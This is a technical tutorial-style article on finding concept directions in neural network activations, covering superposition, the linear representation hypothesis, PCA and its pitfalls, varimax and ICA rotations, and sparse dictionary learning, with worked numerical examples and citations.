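# Finding concept directions in a neural network's activations: PCA, sparse optimisation and the number of vectors

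## Activations, directions and the meanings of "sparse"

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. One of its basic tasks is to find which human-recognisable concepts (a car, a city name, a change of mood in a text) a network represents, and which of its numbers represent them. Each layer of a network turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list for the next layer. The list that a layer produces for one input is an *activation*. A language model processes text in word-sized pieces called tokens, and each layer produces a separate activation for each token.

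A list of three numbers is also a point in three-dimensional space, and a list of 4,096 numbers is a point in 4,096-dimensional space. This is *activation space*, and each of its axes is a *neuron*. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions at an angle to the axes. A *concept vector* is a direction that a method returns to represent a concept. The two main methods are principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to reconstruct each activation from a few vectors in a large set.

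### Reading and writing with a vector

For example, an image classifier might have a layer of three neurons in which the concept vector for "car" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. A picture of a car produces the activation (3, 4, 1). The dot product of the two vectors measures how much "car" the activation contains. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number and adding up the results, which gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. We can increase the amount of "car" by adding a positive multiple of the concept vector to the activation before it passes to the next layer. Adding the vector twice gives (4.2, 5.6, 1) and raises the dot product from 5 to 7.

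Researchers call the second operation steering. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes the best-known case, a "Golden Gate Bridge" vector in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Increasing the vector's coefficient made the model write more about the bridge.

The best vector for reading a concept may differ from the vector that writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with two features. Suppose the network writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8), which are far from perpendicular. Reading "cat" with (1, 0) then adds an error of 0.6 whenever "happy" is present at strength 1. Reading it with (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". So a vector that detects a concept well isn't necessarily the right one to add when steering.

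### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In the three-neuron layer, suppose the vector for "cat" is (0.8, −0.6, 0) and a picture of a cat produces the activations (4, −3, 1). The "cat" vector gives 5 on this picture and 0 on the car picture, while the "car" vector gives 0 and 5, so the vectors separate the two concepts perfectly. But the first neuron responds to both, with a value of 3 for the car and 4 for the cat.

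A neuron that responds strongly to several unrelated kinds of input is *polysemantic*. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, describes one in a vision network that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers generated many images that strongly activate neurons of this kind and found only cats and cars. If the neuron were responding to something cats and cars share, such as sleekness, the images should also have included other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets.

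One explanation is that the layer is short of room. Three perpendicular vectors fill a three-neuron layer: "car", "cat" and, say, (0, 0, 1) for "grass". A fourth has to lean on the others. If "tree" is (0, 0.6, 0.8), a picture with a tree at strength 2 and no car still reads 0.96 for "car". A later neuron can filter this out by ignoring any reading below 1, at the price of missing faint cars. If another active feature leans the same way, though, the false readings add up and pass the threshold. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks live with this: a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. (A *feature* here is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has found it.)

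The trade-off between the number of features and interference is much better in large layers than the three-neuron example suggests. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The remaining interference depends on how many features are active at once. Suppose that at most k features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and that no two vectors overlap by more than ε/k. Then the total interference on any reading is at most ε, because it is the sum of at most k errors, each no larger than ε/k.

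Garg and colleagues use this argument to show that a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough to read each of m features with a single dot product, where k is the number of features active at once. They also prove that this number cannot be much smaller. Squaring m therefore doubles the neurons needed, while doubling k roughly quadruples them. If the network can use any decoding procedure, it needs only about k log(m/k) neurons.

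These are statements about what is possible. To see what training produces, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present on every input, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it represented four of them, using two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, so that an input had 0.5 active features on average, it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

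*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) ran a much larger version, with m = 10,000 equally common features and k = 50 active on average. Below a critical number of neurons, training left some features with vectors of almost zero length, even though nothing distinguished them from the rest. The critical number grows roughly as k log(m/k), which here means a few hundred neurons, give or take a constant factor. When some features were more common than others, the common ones got vectors first. If real networks behave this way, a rare concept may have no direction in a given layer for any method to find. But both experiments use toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real ones.

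Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, because a layer with more features than neurons must use some neurons for several features, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. The first neuron of the car-and-cat layer is polysemantic even though the layer has three neurons and only two features, because those features, while perpendicular to each other, lie at an angle to the neuron axes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists this among the possible causes of polysemanticity. It also lists noise during training, such as the common practice of switching neurons off at random, which can encourage a network to spread one feature over several neurons.

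The choice of method depends on the cause. If the features are only rotated, a set of perpendicular vectors can separate them, using no more vectors than there are neurons. If they are in superposition, no such set can, and one has to look for more vectors than there are neurons, which is more than PCA can return.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes that features are directions, which is called the *linear representation hypothesis*. In Elhage and colleagues' version, activations break down into features that we can understand independently, and each feature has a direction.

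The early evidence was word arithmetic, in which the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". But this arithmetic is less reliable than its reputation suggests. Lee and colleagues report that one widely used set of word vectors scored 75% on the original kind of analogy test and under 30% on a larger one.

They also distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis (all features are linear directions) from a weak one (some are). There is evidence against the strong form. For instance, language models place the days of the week around a circle, which doesn't fit on one line. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers, the design behind current language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well. But according to *From Data Statistics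 to Feature Geometry* (2026), such circles can also arise when a network compresses features that are individually linear, so a circle alone doesn't refute the hypothesis.

The weak form has the opposite problem, since no counterexample can refute a claim about "some" features. Lee and colleagues propose that anyone making the claim should name the model, layer, feature and data, and say whether they mean that the feature can be read from the activations or that the network uses it. This seems right, and it lets researchers test the hypothesis case by case rather than treat it as a justification for every linear method.

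### One factorisation, three kinds of sparsity

Suppose one records n activations from a layer of d neurons and stacks them as the rows of a table A. The methods for finding concept vectors nearly all try to write this table as a product:

A ≈ ZD

D is the *dictionary*. Each of its m rows is a concept vector with d entries, and m is the dictionary's *width*. Each row of Z is the *code* for one input. It holds m coefficients, which are the amounts of each concept vector in that input's activation. With "car", "cat" and "grass" as the dictionary, the car picture (3, 4, 1) has the code (5, 0, 1) and the cat picture (4, −3, 1) has the code (0, 5, 1).

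*Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) describes an analysis of the chess program AlphaZero. The researchers took 10,000 positions with 64 squares each, which gave 640,000 activations of 256 numbers each. They factorised these into 36 vectors and a 640,000 × 36 table of coefficients, using a method related to PCA that allows no negative numbers. They chose 36 after trying a range of values.

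A ≈ ZD has far too many solutions. For example, the neurons themselves can serve as the dictionary, with vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The code for the car picture is then just its activation, (3, 4, 1), so the fit is exact but uninformative. Picking out "car" and "cat" requires another criterion, usually sparsity. The neuron dictionary needs three non-zero coefficients for each picture, while the concept dictionary needs two. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains why sparsity helps in general. Rotating a dictionary with dense codes doesn't worsen the fit, but most rotations of a dictionary with sparse codes destroy the sparsity.

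*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K vectors from some true dictionary, that the inputs exercise every combination of K features richly enough, and that small sets of vectors never come close to cancelling out. Under these assumptions, no other dictionary of this kind can describe every activation with fewer than K coefficients, and any dictionary with fewer vectors needs at least 2K coefficients for some activations.

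Their example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when both are present, but the person then has to describe a tree without a sidewalk as "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk". The theorem assumes an exact form of the linear representation hypothesis, so it can't show that real activations have such a dictionary. It does show that the width and the number of coefficients are linked, and that one can't judge either alone.

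"Sparse" has two other meanings in this literature, and they are not interchangeable with the one just used.

*Sparse codes* have few non-zero coefficients in each row of Z, so each input uses few vectors. Superposition requires this kind of sparsity, and sparse autoencoders are trained to produce it. Each vector can still involve any number of neurons.

*Sparse vectors* means that each row of D has few non-zero entries, so each concept involves few neurons. The neuron dictionary has the sparsest possible vectors, with one neuron each, but its codes have no zeros. The concept dictionary has sparser codes and denser vectors, so improving one kind of sparsity can worsen the other. Sparse vectors make sense only where the individual axes mean something. Elhage and colleagues observe that this holds for layers that apply a non-linear function to each number separately. It doesn't hold for the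 residual stream, the running total that a transformer's layers add to, where any other set of axes would work equally well.

*Group sparsity* sorts the rows of D into groups and lets each input use only a few groups, with no limit on the coefficients inside a group. It suits features that need more than one direction. For example, placing Tuesday on the circle of weekdays takes two vectors, usually both with non-zero coefficients. If both vectors are in the same group, they count as one group instead of two coefficients.

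### Three places to start

Someone who wants to find everything a layer represents has to choose the dictionary's width and how sparse the codes should be, without knowing the true number of features. Hänni and colleagues describe a test on artificial data in which a sparse autoencoder recovered the planted features well, provided that the experimenters set the width and sparsity correctly. Results were mixed on real networks, which had no planted features to check against.

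Interpreting a single puzzling neuron is a smaller problem, but it can still be hard to decide how many parts to split the neuron into. In the textbook case, a vision neuron fires for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Splitting it into two parts would give cats and cars, and a third part would separate the cat faces from the legs. We can't tell from the neuron's output alone which division matches the features the network uses.

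Someone who already has a concept in mind usually wants only one vector, but must decide exactly what counts as the concept and which examples to contrast. Lee and colleagues describe a search for the board state inside a small language model trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish black stones from white ones were only 62–75% accurate, which on its own looks like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy in the middle of the network rose to 99%.

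## Using PCA, and what its components mean

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest way to find Z and D in A ≈ ZD, and it takes the least compute. It finds the k perpendicular vectors that reconstruct the activations with the smallest total squared error, and a single input may use any number of them. PCA computes these vectors directly, without a training run, so most of the decisions are about how to prepare the table A.

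### Preparing the activations

Using PCA starts with choosing a layer and a set of inputs. PCA ranks directions by variance, so a feature shows up only if it varies across those inputs. If a feature is present in a fraction p of them, always at strength 1, its variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the feature is present in half the inputs, 0.09 when it is in 10%, about 0.001 when it is in one in a thousand, and zero when it is in all of them. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a set of dog pictures that all show the dog's head. PCA will miss the head, even if the network relies on it to recognise dogs. Adding pictures of other things would let PCA find it.

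With a language model, one also has to choose which tokens' activations to use. A can have one row per token, or one row per text, averaged over its tokens. Averaging favours properties of the whole text, such as its language, because a feature active at strength 1 on only one token in a hundred shrinks to 0.01. The first token needs special care because in many models its activations are large enough to dominate the first component. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that leaving it out cut the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

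Pooling activations from several layers adds another source of variance. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) plotted last-token activations from all the layers of three language models on their principal components, and the points formed smooth curves ordered by layer. This is useful for studying depth but makes concepts harder to find.

The next step, centring, is to subtract the average activation from every row, so that PCA describes how inputs differ from the average. Some researchers skip this. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, complain that some fields use the name "singular value decomposition" only for the uncentred version, so it's worth checking whether a paper centred its data.

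PCA's components depend on the scale of each variable. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical study of atomic charges, shows that doubling one variable changes the components, unless one first divides each variable by its standard deviation. For activations, this means giving every neuron a variance of 1, so that a few high-variance neurons don't dominate the components. According to *Representation Analysis, A Reading Path*, a blog's summary of the literature, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three "rogue dimensions" dominate the similarity between activations in models such as GPT-2, although removing them barely changes the models' outputs. But standardising also gives a neuron that barely varies as much weight as one that varies a lot. And it makes the result depend on the choice of axes, which is hard to justify in the residual stream, where the axes are mostly arbitrary.

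One can instead rescale the rows by dividing each activation by its own length before centring. This limits the influence of a few huge activations without singling out any axis. However, the activations for a faint car and an obvious car become identical if they point in the same direction.

### Deriving the components

Let A be the centred table, with n rows and d columns, and let v be a vector of length 1. Each input's *score* on v is the dot product of its activation with v. The variance of these scores is vᵀSv, where S = AᵀA/(n − 1) is the d × d *covariance matrix*. The diagonal of S holds the variance of each neuron, and the other entries show how pairs of neurons vary together.

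PC1 is the unit vector that makes vᵀSv as large as possible. (Without the restriction on length there would be no answer, since doubling v quadruples the variance.) Jolliffe and Cadima derive it with a Lagrange multiplier λ, by maximising vᵀSv − λ(vᵀv − 1). Setting the derivative to zero gives

Sv = λv

So v must be an *eigenvector* of S, a vector that S scales without turning, and λ is its *eigenvalue*. Multiplying both sides by vᵀ gives vᵀSv = λ, so the variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. PC1 is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier components.

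Software usually gets the same result from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes A as ULVᵀ. The columns of V are the components, and UL holds the scores. L is a diagonal matrix of singular values. Squaring these values and dividing by n − 1 gives the variances. If we keep k components, the first k columns of V become the rows of the dictionary D, and the first k columns of UL become the codes Z. The reconstruction is ZD plus the average activation.

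PCA's components are always perpendicular, whatever the angles between the features. There are at most d of them, or n − 1 if that is smaller, so 500 inputs yield no more than 499 components even in a layer of 4,096 neurons. Their signs are arbitrary, because if v satisfies the equation then so does −v. One program may return a component that rises with formal language while another returns one that falls with it. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) fixes the sign by putting the longer tail of scores on the positive side, which suits features that are usually absent and occasionally strong.

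### Variance is not use

PCA's ranking also has little to do with how much the network relies on a direction. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one (a linear function) and a hard one (a highly non-linear function). It reported both perfectly on new data, and its final layer read both in the same way. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the preceding layer, and the hard feature for about 5%. The first few components showed clear clusters for the easy feature but no visible trace of the hard one.

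The gap has at least two causes. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A network can also compute a non-linear feature in several non-equivalent ways, which spreads the feature's variance over more directions.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the earlier paper behind this example, removed the top components one at a time, and the network lost the easy feature before the hard one. Adding another easy feature to the task moved the hard one down by one more component. So someone who inspects only the first few components may see only easy features, no matter how much the network uses the hard ones.

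These were small networks on artificial tasks, but the same thing happens in language models. *Fresh in memory* (2025) showed that a linear classifier can predict from a model's activations whether material appeared in an earlier or later round of fine-tuning. On a plot of PC1 against PC2, the two groups overlapped completely. The first ten components together accounted for less than 30% of the variance, and the signal lay in low-variance directions.

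Sometimes it is better to remove the top components. The same blog summary reports that Mu and Viswanath found a few dominant directions in word vectors that tracked word frequency rather than meaning. Removing them (about three for 300-dimensional vectors) improved results on tests of word similarity and analogy.

### Two features that PCA can't identify

PCA can fail to find the features even when they are perpendicular and equally strong. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, where the first feature writes (1, 0) and the second writes (0, 1). Each feature is active on 10% of inputs with strength 1. Each has its own neuron, so there is no superposition and neither neuron is polysemantic.

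Suppose first that the features never occur together. Then 10% of activations are (1, 0), 10% are (0, 1) and the rest are (0, 0). Each neuron has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.1 − 0.1² = 0.09. The covariance is the average product of the two neurons minus the product of their means, which is 0 − 0.1² = −0.01. S therefore has rows (0.09, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.09). Its eigenvectors are (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.10, and (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0.08.

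So PC1 is the difference between the two features and PC2 is their sum, and neither component is itself a feature. Someone who looked at the inputs with extreme scores on PC1 would find the first feature at one end and the second at the other, and might well conclude that the network represents a contrast between them.

Now suppose that the features are independent, so that both are active together on 1% of inputs. The covariance is 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and S has 0.09 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.09, so any perpendicular pair is a correct answer, including the true features. In practice, chance correlations in the sample determine which pair the software returns, and a fresh sample gives a different one.

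Without centring, the results for the two cases swap. Uncentred PCA uses the matrix S + μμᵀ, where μ is the average activation, here (0.1, 0.1). The added term raises the eigenvalue of the sum direction, which is parallel to μ, by 0.02 and leaves the eigenvalue of the difference direction unchanged.

| | Centred | Not centred |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0.10 (difference), 0.08 (sum) | 0.10 twice (any rotation) |
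| Independent | 0.09 twice (any rotation) | 0.11 (sum), 0.09 (difference) |

PCA can recover both features if their variances differ. If the first feature is active on 20% of inputs and the features are independent, centred PCA gives variances of 0.16 and 0.09 and returns both features exactly. But if the two features never occur together, PC1 tilts about 15° away from the first feature. If their vectors aren't perpendicular, PCA cannot return both.

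PCA uses only means, variances and covariances (first- and second-order statistics), which aren't enough to identify the features. A round, featureless Gaussian cloud with a variance of 0.09 in every direction has the same covariance matrix as our two independent features.

Near-ties between eigenvalues may also be one reason PCA's components can be unstable. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from different subsets of images and measured how much the vectors disagreed, using three image classifiers and ten classes of image. PCA's disagreement scores were 0.38 to 0.43, compared with 0.14 to 0.17 for non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows no negative numbers in its coefficients or vectors, and 0.04 to 0.08 for simple clustering. PCA had the best reconstruction of the three, as it must in theory, but it used every vector for every image.

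### How many components to keep

Raising k in PCA adds components without changing the earlier ones. PC1 to PC10 are the same whether you compute 10 components or 100, so you can compute a long list and decide afterwards where to stop. With most sparse methods, asking for more vectors can change all of them.

The usual rule is to keep enough components to explain a chosen percentage of the variance. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70% as a common cut-off and call it subjective. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) applied PCA to activations from six language models, after dividing each activation by its length and then centring. Thirty components explained 40–90% of the variance in around 5,000 dimensions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models work in a low-dimensional subspace. However, the activations all came from prompts containing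 worked examples of a task, and were pooled over all tokens and layers. The small network above also shows that a feature can matter a great deal even if it accounts for only 5% of the variance.

A threshold close to 100% can be used to measure how many dimensions a network uses. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) counts the components needed to reach such a threshold and tracks that count during training. This is more defensible than treating the count as the number of concepts, since many features in superposition can share those dimensions.

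Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that the analyst chooses any such threshold, and that it should match the finest detail the network has learned. They offer this as an aim for future tools, and there is no standard way yet to check whether a threshold matches that detail.

Another approach is to plot the components' variances from largest to smallest and look for a sudden drop. Rohe and Zeng did this with a table of 300,000 New York Times articles and the words in them. They computed 50 components, discarded 12 that a handful of unusual articles dominated, and found a drop after the eighth of the remaining 38. Often the variances decline smoothly, so there is no obvious place to cut.

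Another way to decide which components to keep is to shuffle each neuron's values separately across the inputs and run PCA again. Shuffling preserves each neuron's variance but destroys the relationships between neurons. A component is worth keeping if its variance is larger than the shuffled data usually produce. This test guards against mistaking noise for structure, but it detects correlation between neurons rather than features. With our two independent features, shuffling changes nothing, so neither component passes. If the features never occur together, the shuffled variances are about 0.09, so the test keeps the difference component (0.10) and rejects the sum component (0.08).

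*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* sets k using TwoNN, which estimates the data's intrinsic dimension from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. But intrinsic dimension is the number of dimensions along a curve or curved surface, so it is one for the circle of weekdays, even though PCA needs two components to capture that circle.

### What PCA is good for

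PCA is much better at finding a subspace than at finding the directions inside it. In the two-feature example, the components are wrong or arbitrary, but the plane they span contains both features. Similarly, if a few features account for most of the variance in a large layer, the first k components can span roughly the same space as those features, even when no component means anything on its own. If a concept is a circle or another shape that needs several dimensions, the goal is to find the subspace anyway.

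This makes PCA a good form of compression. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) presents a tool that lets a user draw a candidate concept direction on a plot of images and immediately see how strongly it affects the classifier's prediction. Calculating this in the full activation space was too slow for an interactive display, so the tool projects the activations and the gradients (which measure how the prediction responds to small changes in the activations) onto principal components. The result is approximate, but acceptable for deciding which directions to test properly.

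PCA can also find a concept directly if one contrast dominates the data. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of nine measurements of each of 88 fossil teeth. PC1 accounted for 78.8% of the variance and had the same sign for every measurement, so it represented size. PC2 accounted for 16.7% and contrasted length with height and width, so it represented shape. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the first component of some GPT-style embeddings correlated with people's judgements of well-being. Researchers who want a particular concept often run PCA on pairs of inputs that differ only in that concept, so that it becomes the dominant contrast.

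Activations have thousands of dimensions and vary for many more reasons than fossil teeth do, so clean components are less common. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) looked for directions behind sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. The researchers took the top ten components in each of three models and listed the words that each direction makes the model more likely to output. At one end these were analytical words such as "reasoning" and "rationale", and at the other they were a mix of words of agreement ("indeed", "correct") and scraps of programming code with no apparent connection to sycophancy.

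PCA is a low-compute baseline that more compute-intensive methods should beat. Delisle and Tan compared it with sparse autoencoders that used 64 vectors per activation, excluding the outsized first component from the measurement. The autoencoders reconstructed activations better than 64 principal components did, but still missed 12–33% of the remaining variance.

### Rotating the components

If PCA has found the right subspace with the wrong axes, one can try rotating the axes. Suppose we have kept k components, so that A ≈ ULVᵀ, and let R be any rotation of k dimensions. Then

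ULVᵀ = (UR)(RᵀLVᵀ)

because RRᵀ cancels out. UR is a new table of codes and RᵀLVᵀ is a new dictionary, and the reconstruction is exactly as good as before. The new vectors don't even have to be perpendicular, since L stretches the axes by different amounts.

Statisticians have long argued over whether this freedom makes rotation pointless. Rohe and Zeng trace the objection to a 1956 result that every rotation fits equally well if the underlying factors are Gaussian. They reply that the Gaussian is a special case, because a theorem of Maxwell's shows that it is the only distribution of independent variables that looks the same after any rotation. If the features have another distribution, the data contain information about the right axes that PCA doesn't use.

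*Varimax*, the most popular way to choose a rotation, maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the codes. A rotation leaves the sum of the squares unchanged, but the sum of the fourth powers is larger when a few coefficients are large and the rest are near zero. For example, the squares sum to about 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), but the fourth powers sum to 1 for the first and about 0.5 for the second. Varimax therefore favours sparse codes without penalising coefficients directly.

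The two independent features show why this works. Varimax depends on *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the centred scores divided by the square of their variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for distributions with heavier tails. The kurtosis is 8.1 along either feature's axis and 5.6 along the diagonal. The variance is 0.09 in both directions, so PCA can't distinguish them, but varimax picks the features because the kurtosis is higher there. In the other case, where the features never occur together, varimax rotates the sum and the difference by 45° and ends up about 3° from the true features.

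Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers independent factors with a kurtosis above 3, apart from their order and sign. They also prove that any variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time has a kurtosis above 3. Most features people look for in activations are supposed to be at least that rare, so the kurtosis condition is plausible. Independence is less plausible because real concepts come in clusters. For example, a text that mentions a beach is more likely than most to mention the sea. The data must also be centred, because otherwise even independent factors aren't perpendicular in the data, and a rotation alone can't separate them.

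In the 1940s, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a visual check that plots the scores on two components against each other. If the points form streaks radiating from the centre, as they did in the New York Times data, there are sparse factors to find, and a good rotation lines the streaks up with the axes. If the points form a round cloud, there is little reason to trust any rotation. The amount of data also matters. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, gives a sample size sufficient for varimax to recover the rotation, and it grows without limit as the kurtosis approaches 3.

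"Varimax" can refer to rotations with different aims. Rohe and Zeng rotate the codes to make them sparse, which is what is needed to find features in superposition, while Jolliffe and Cadima describe a varimax rotation that favours sparse vectors.

Adding another principal component leaves the earlier ones unchanged, but this is no longer true after rotation. Jolliffe and Cadima warn that rotating one more component can make the rotated components look quite different, and that the number rotated often matters more than the rotation criterion. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) computes the rotated directions one at a time, so one can stop early, but one must still decide beforehand how many components to rotate.

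*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is closely related to PCA. It centres the activations and then *whitens* them by projecting them onto the principal components and rescaling each to a variance of 1. Every direction then has the same variance, so variance can't influence the result. Finally, ICA finds the rotation that makes the scores as non-Gaussian as possible.

Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that interpretability researchers dismissed ICA too early because standard software handles activations badly. When they ran it on a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, it converged in only 2 of the 12 layers. Dividing each activation by its length first raised this to 8, and also accepting results in which a few components hadn't converged raised it to 10. ICA gives two vectors per component, one for reading it and one for writing it, which suits features whose directions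 aren't perpendicular.

Liu and Han then compared ICA with published sparse autoencoders and with PCA on three models, the largest with about two billion parameters. When a classifier had to recognise a concept from a few components, ICA was competitive with the autoencoders and consistently beat PCA. Liu and Han also changed the components tied to one concept and checked whether other concepts stayed intact. ICA did better than the autoencoders on this test when the number of changed components was small or moderate. The autoencoders' vectors were also more non-Gaussian than random directions, although they were not trained to be, which suggests that the two methods partly pick up the same structure.

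Liu and Han recommend using ICA for a first look at a model, to help decide where a larger dictionary is worth training. But ICA, like PCA, can find at most one vector per neuron, which is too few for a layer in superposition.

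## Learning vectors under a sparsity constraint

To find more vectors than a layer has neurons, one has to give up PCA's requirement that the vectors be perpendicular. Something has to replace it, because a dictionary with more vectors than neurons can usually reconstruct every activation exactly in infinitely many ways. The usual replacement is a restriction on the codes. The general problem, called *dictionary learning*, is to choose Z and D so as to

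minimise ‖A − ZD‖², subject to a constraint on Z, on D or on both

where ‖A − ZD‖² is the total squared difference between the activations and their reconstructions.

### One objective, several constraints

Fel and colleagues point out that the common methods for extracting concepts from image classifiers all solve this problem and differ only in the constraint they impose. PCA is the version without a sparsity constraint.

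| Method | Constraint | Vectors used per input |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | Perpendicular vectors of length 1 | All |
| k-means | Each code is a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | No negative numbers in Z or D | Some |
| Sparse coding | A penalty or limit on the coefficients | Few |
| Sparse autoencoder | The same, with a network computing the codes | Few |

*K-means* groups activations into clusters and replaces each activation with a single vector, the average of its cluster. This keeps reconstructions close to real activations, but it can't combine concepts. Suppose some pictures show a car, some a cat and some both. K-means needs a third vector for the pictures with both, even though they contain no new concept. With ten features that occur independently, it would need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 vectors to cover every combination.

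*Non-negative matrix factorisation* (NMF) lets an input use any number of vectors, but it can only add them. One vector can't cancel part of another, so many coefficients end up at zero, and the vectors tend to represent parts of things. The vectors can't contain negative numbers either, so an NMF dictionary could not include the "cat" vector (0.8, −0.6, 0). NMF suits layers whose activations are never negative, such as those that end in a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero).

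Fel and colleagues' comparison, which showed PCA's vectors to be unstable, used the second-to-last layer of each classifier and 16,000 images per class. PCA's relative reconstruction error was 0.54 to 0.73, depending on the classifier. NMF's was only 0.02 to 0.03 higher, and k-means' was 0.11 to 0.12 higher. None of PCA's coefficients were zero, compared with 44–68% of NMF's and 95% of k-means'. Because k-means assigns each image to a single vector, its 95% implies about 20 vectors per class, so NMF used roughly 6 to 11 of them per image.

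Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is a promising middle ground, and in these results it produces sparse codes with very little loss of accuracy. But the comparison used 20 vectors, far fewer than the number of neurons in such a layer, so we can learn little from it about separating features in superposition. NMF also has no setting for how sparse the codes should be.

*Sparse coding* adds that setting. In its most common form, one minimises

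‖A − ZD‖² + λ × (the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients)

while keeping every dictionary vector at length 1. The second term is the *L1 penalty*, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable in exchange for smaller coefficients. The classical algorithm alternates between two steps. It first holds D fixed and finds the best code for each activation, and then holds the codes fixed and finds the best D. Each step is much easier than solving for both at once. The method dates from the 1990s, when researchers applied it to images.

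*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) adds another method, archetypal analysis, which requires every dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations. The paper also describes how non-negative coefficients restrict reconstructions to a cone, the set of all sums of non-negative multiples of the dictionary vectors. PCA allows negative coefficients, so its reconstructions can fill a whole plane or larger subspace. With non-negative coefficients, a "car" vector can be added in larger or smaller amounts, but the opposite direction needs its own vector.

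### Why sparsity picks out a basis

In the two-neuron layer from the PCA example, the features have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each feature is active on 10% of inputs. When the features are independent, PCA can return any rotation of these vectors, such as the 45° rotation (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The true and rotated pairs both reconstruct every activation exactly, but with different coefficients. *L0* is the number of non-zero coefficients in a code (the list of coefficients for one activation), and *L1* is the sum of their absolute values.

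| Activation | True vectors | Rotated vectors |
|---|---|---|
| One feature active, (1, 0) | L0 = 1, L1 = 1 | L0 = 2, L1 = 1.41 |
| Both features active, (1, 1) | L0 = 2, L1 = 2 | L0 = 1, L1 = 1.41 |

The squares of the coefficients have the same sum under either pair, so a penalty on squares couldn't tell the pairs apart.

The rotated vectors give a lower L1 and L0 when both features are active, so which vectors are sparser on average depends on how often that happens. If the features are independent and each is active on 10% of inputs, 18% of inputs contain exactly one feature and 1% contain both. The average L1 is then 0.20 for the true vectors and 0.27 for the rotated ones, and the average L0 is 0.20 for the true vectors and 0.37 for the rotated ones. The ratio of the rotated vectors' average L1 to the true vectors' falls as the features become more common, and the true vectors have the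 lower L1 only when each feature is active on less than about 59% of inputs.

If the features never occur together, centred PCA returns the difference and sum of their vectors, which is the rotated pair. The average L1 norm of the coefficients is 0.28 for that pair and 0.20 for the true vectors, so an L1 penalty selects the true vectors instead.

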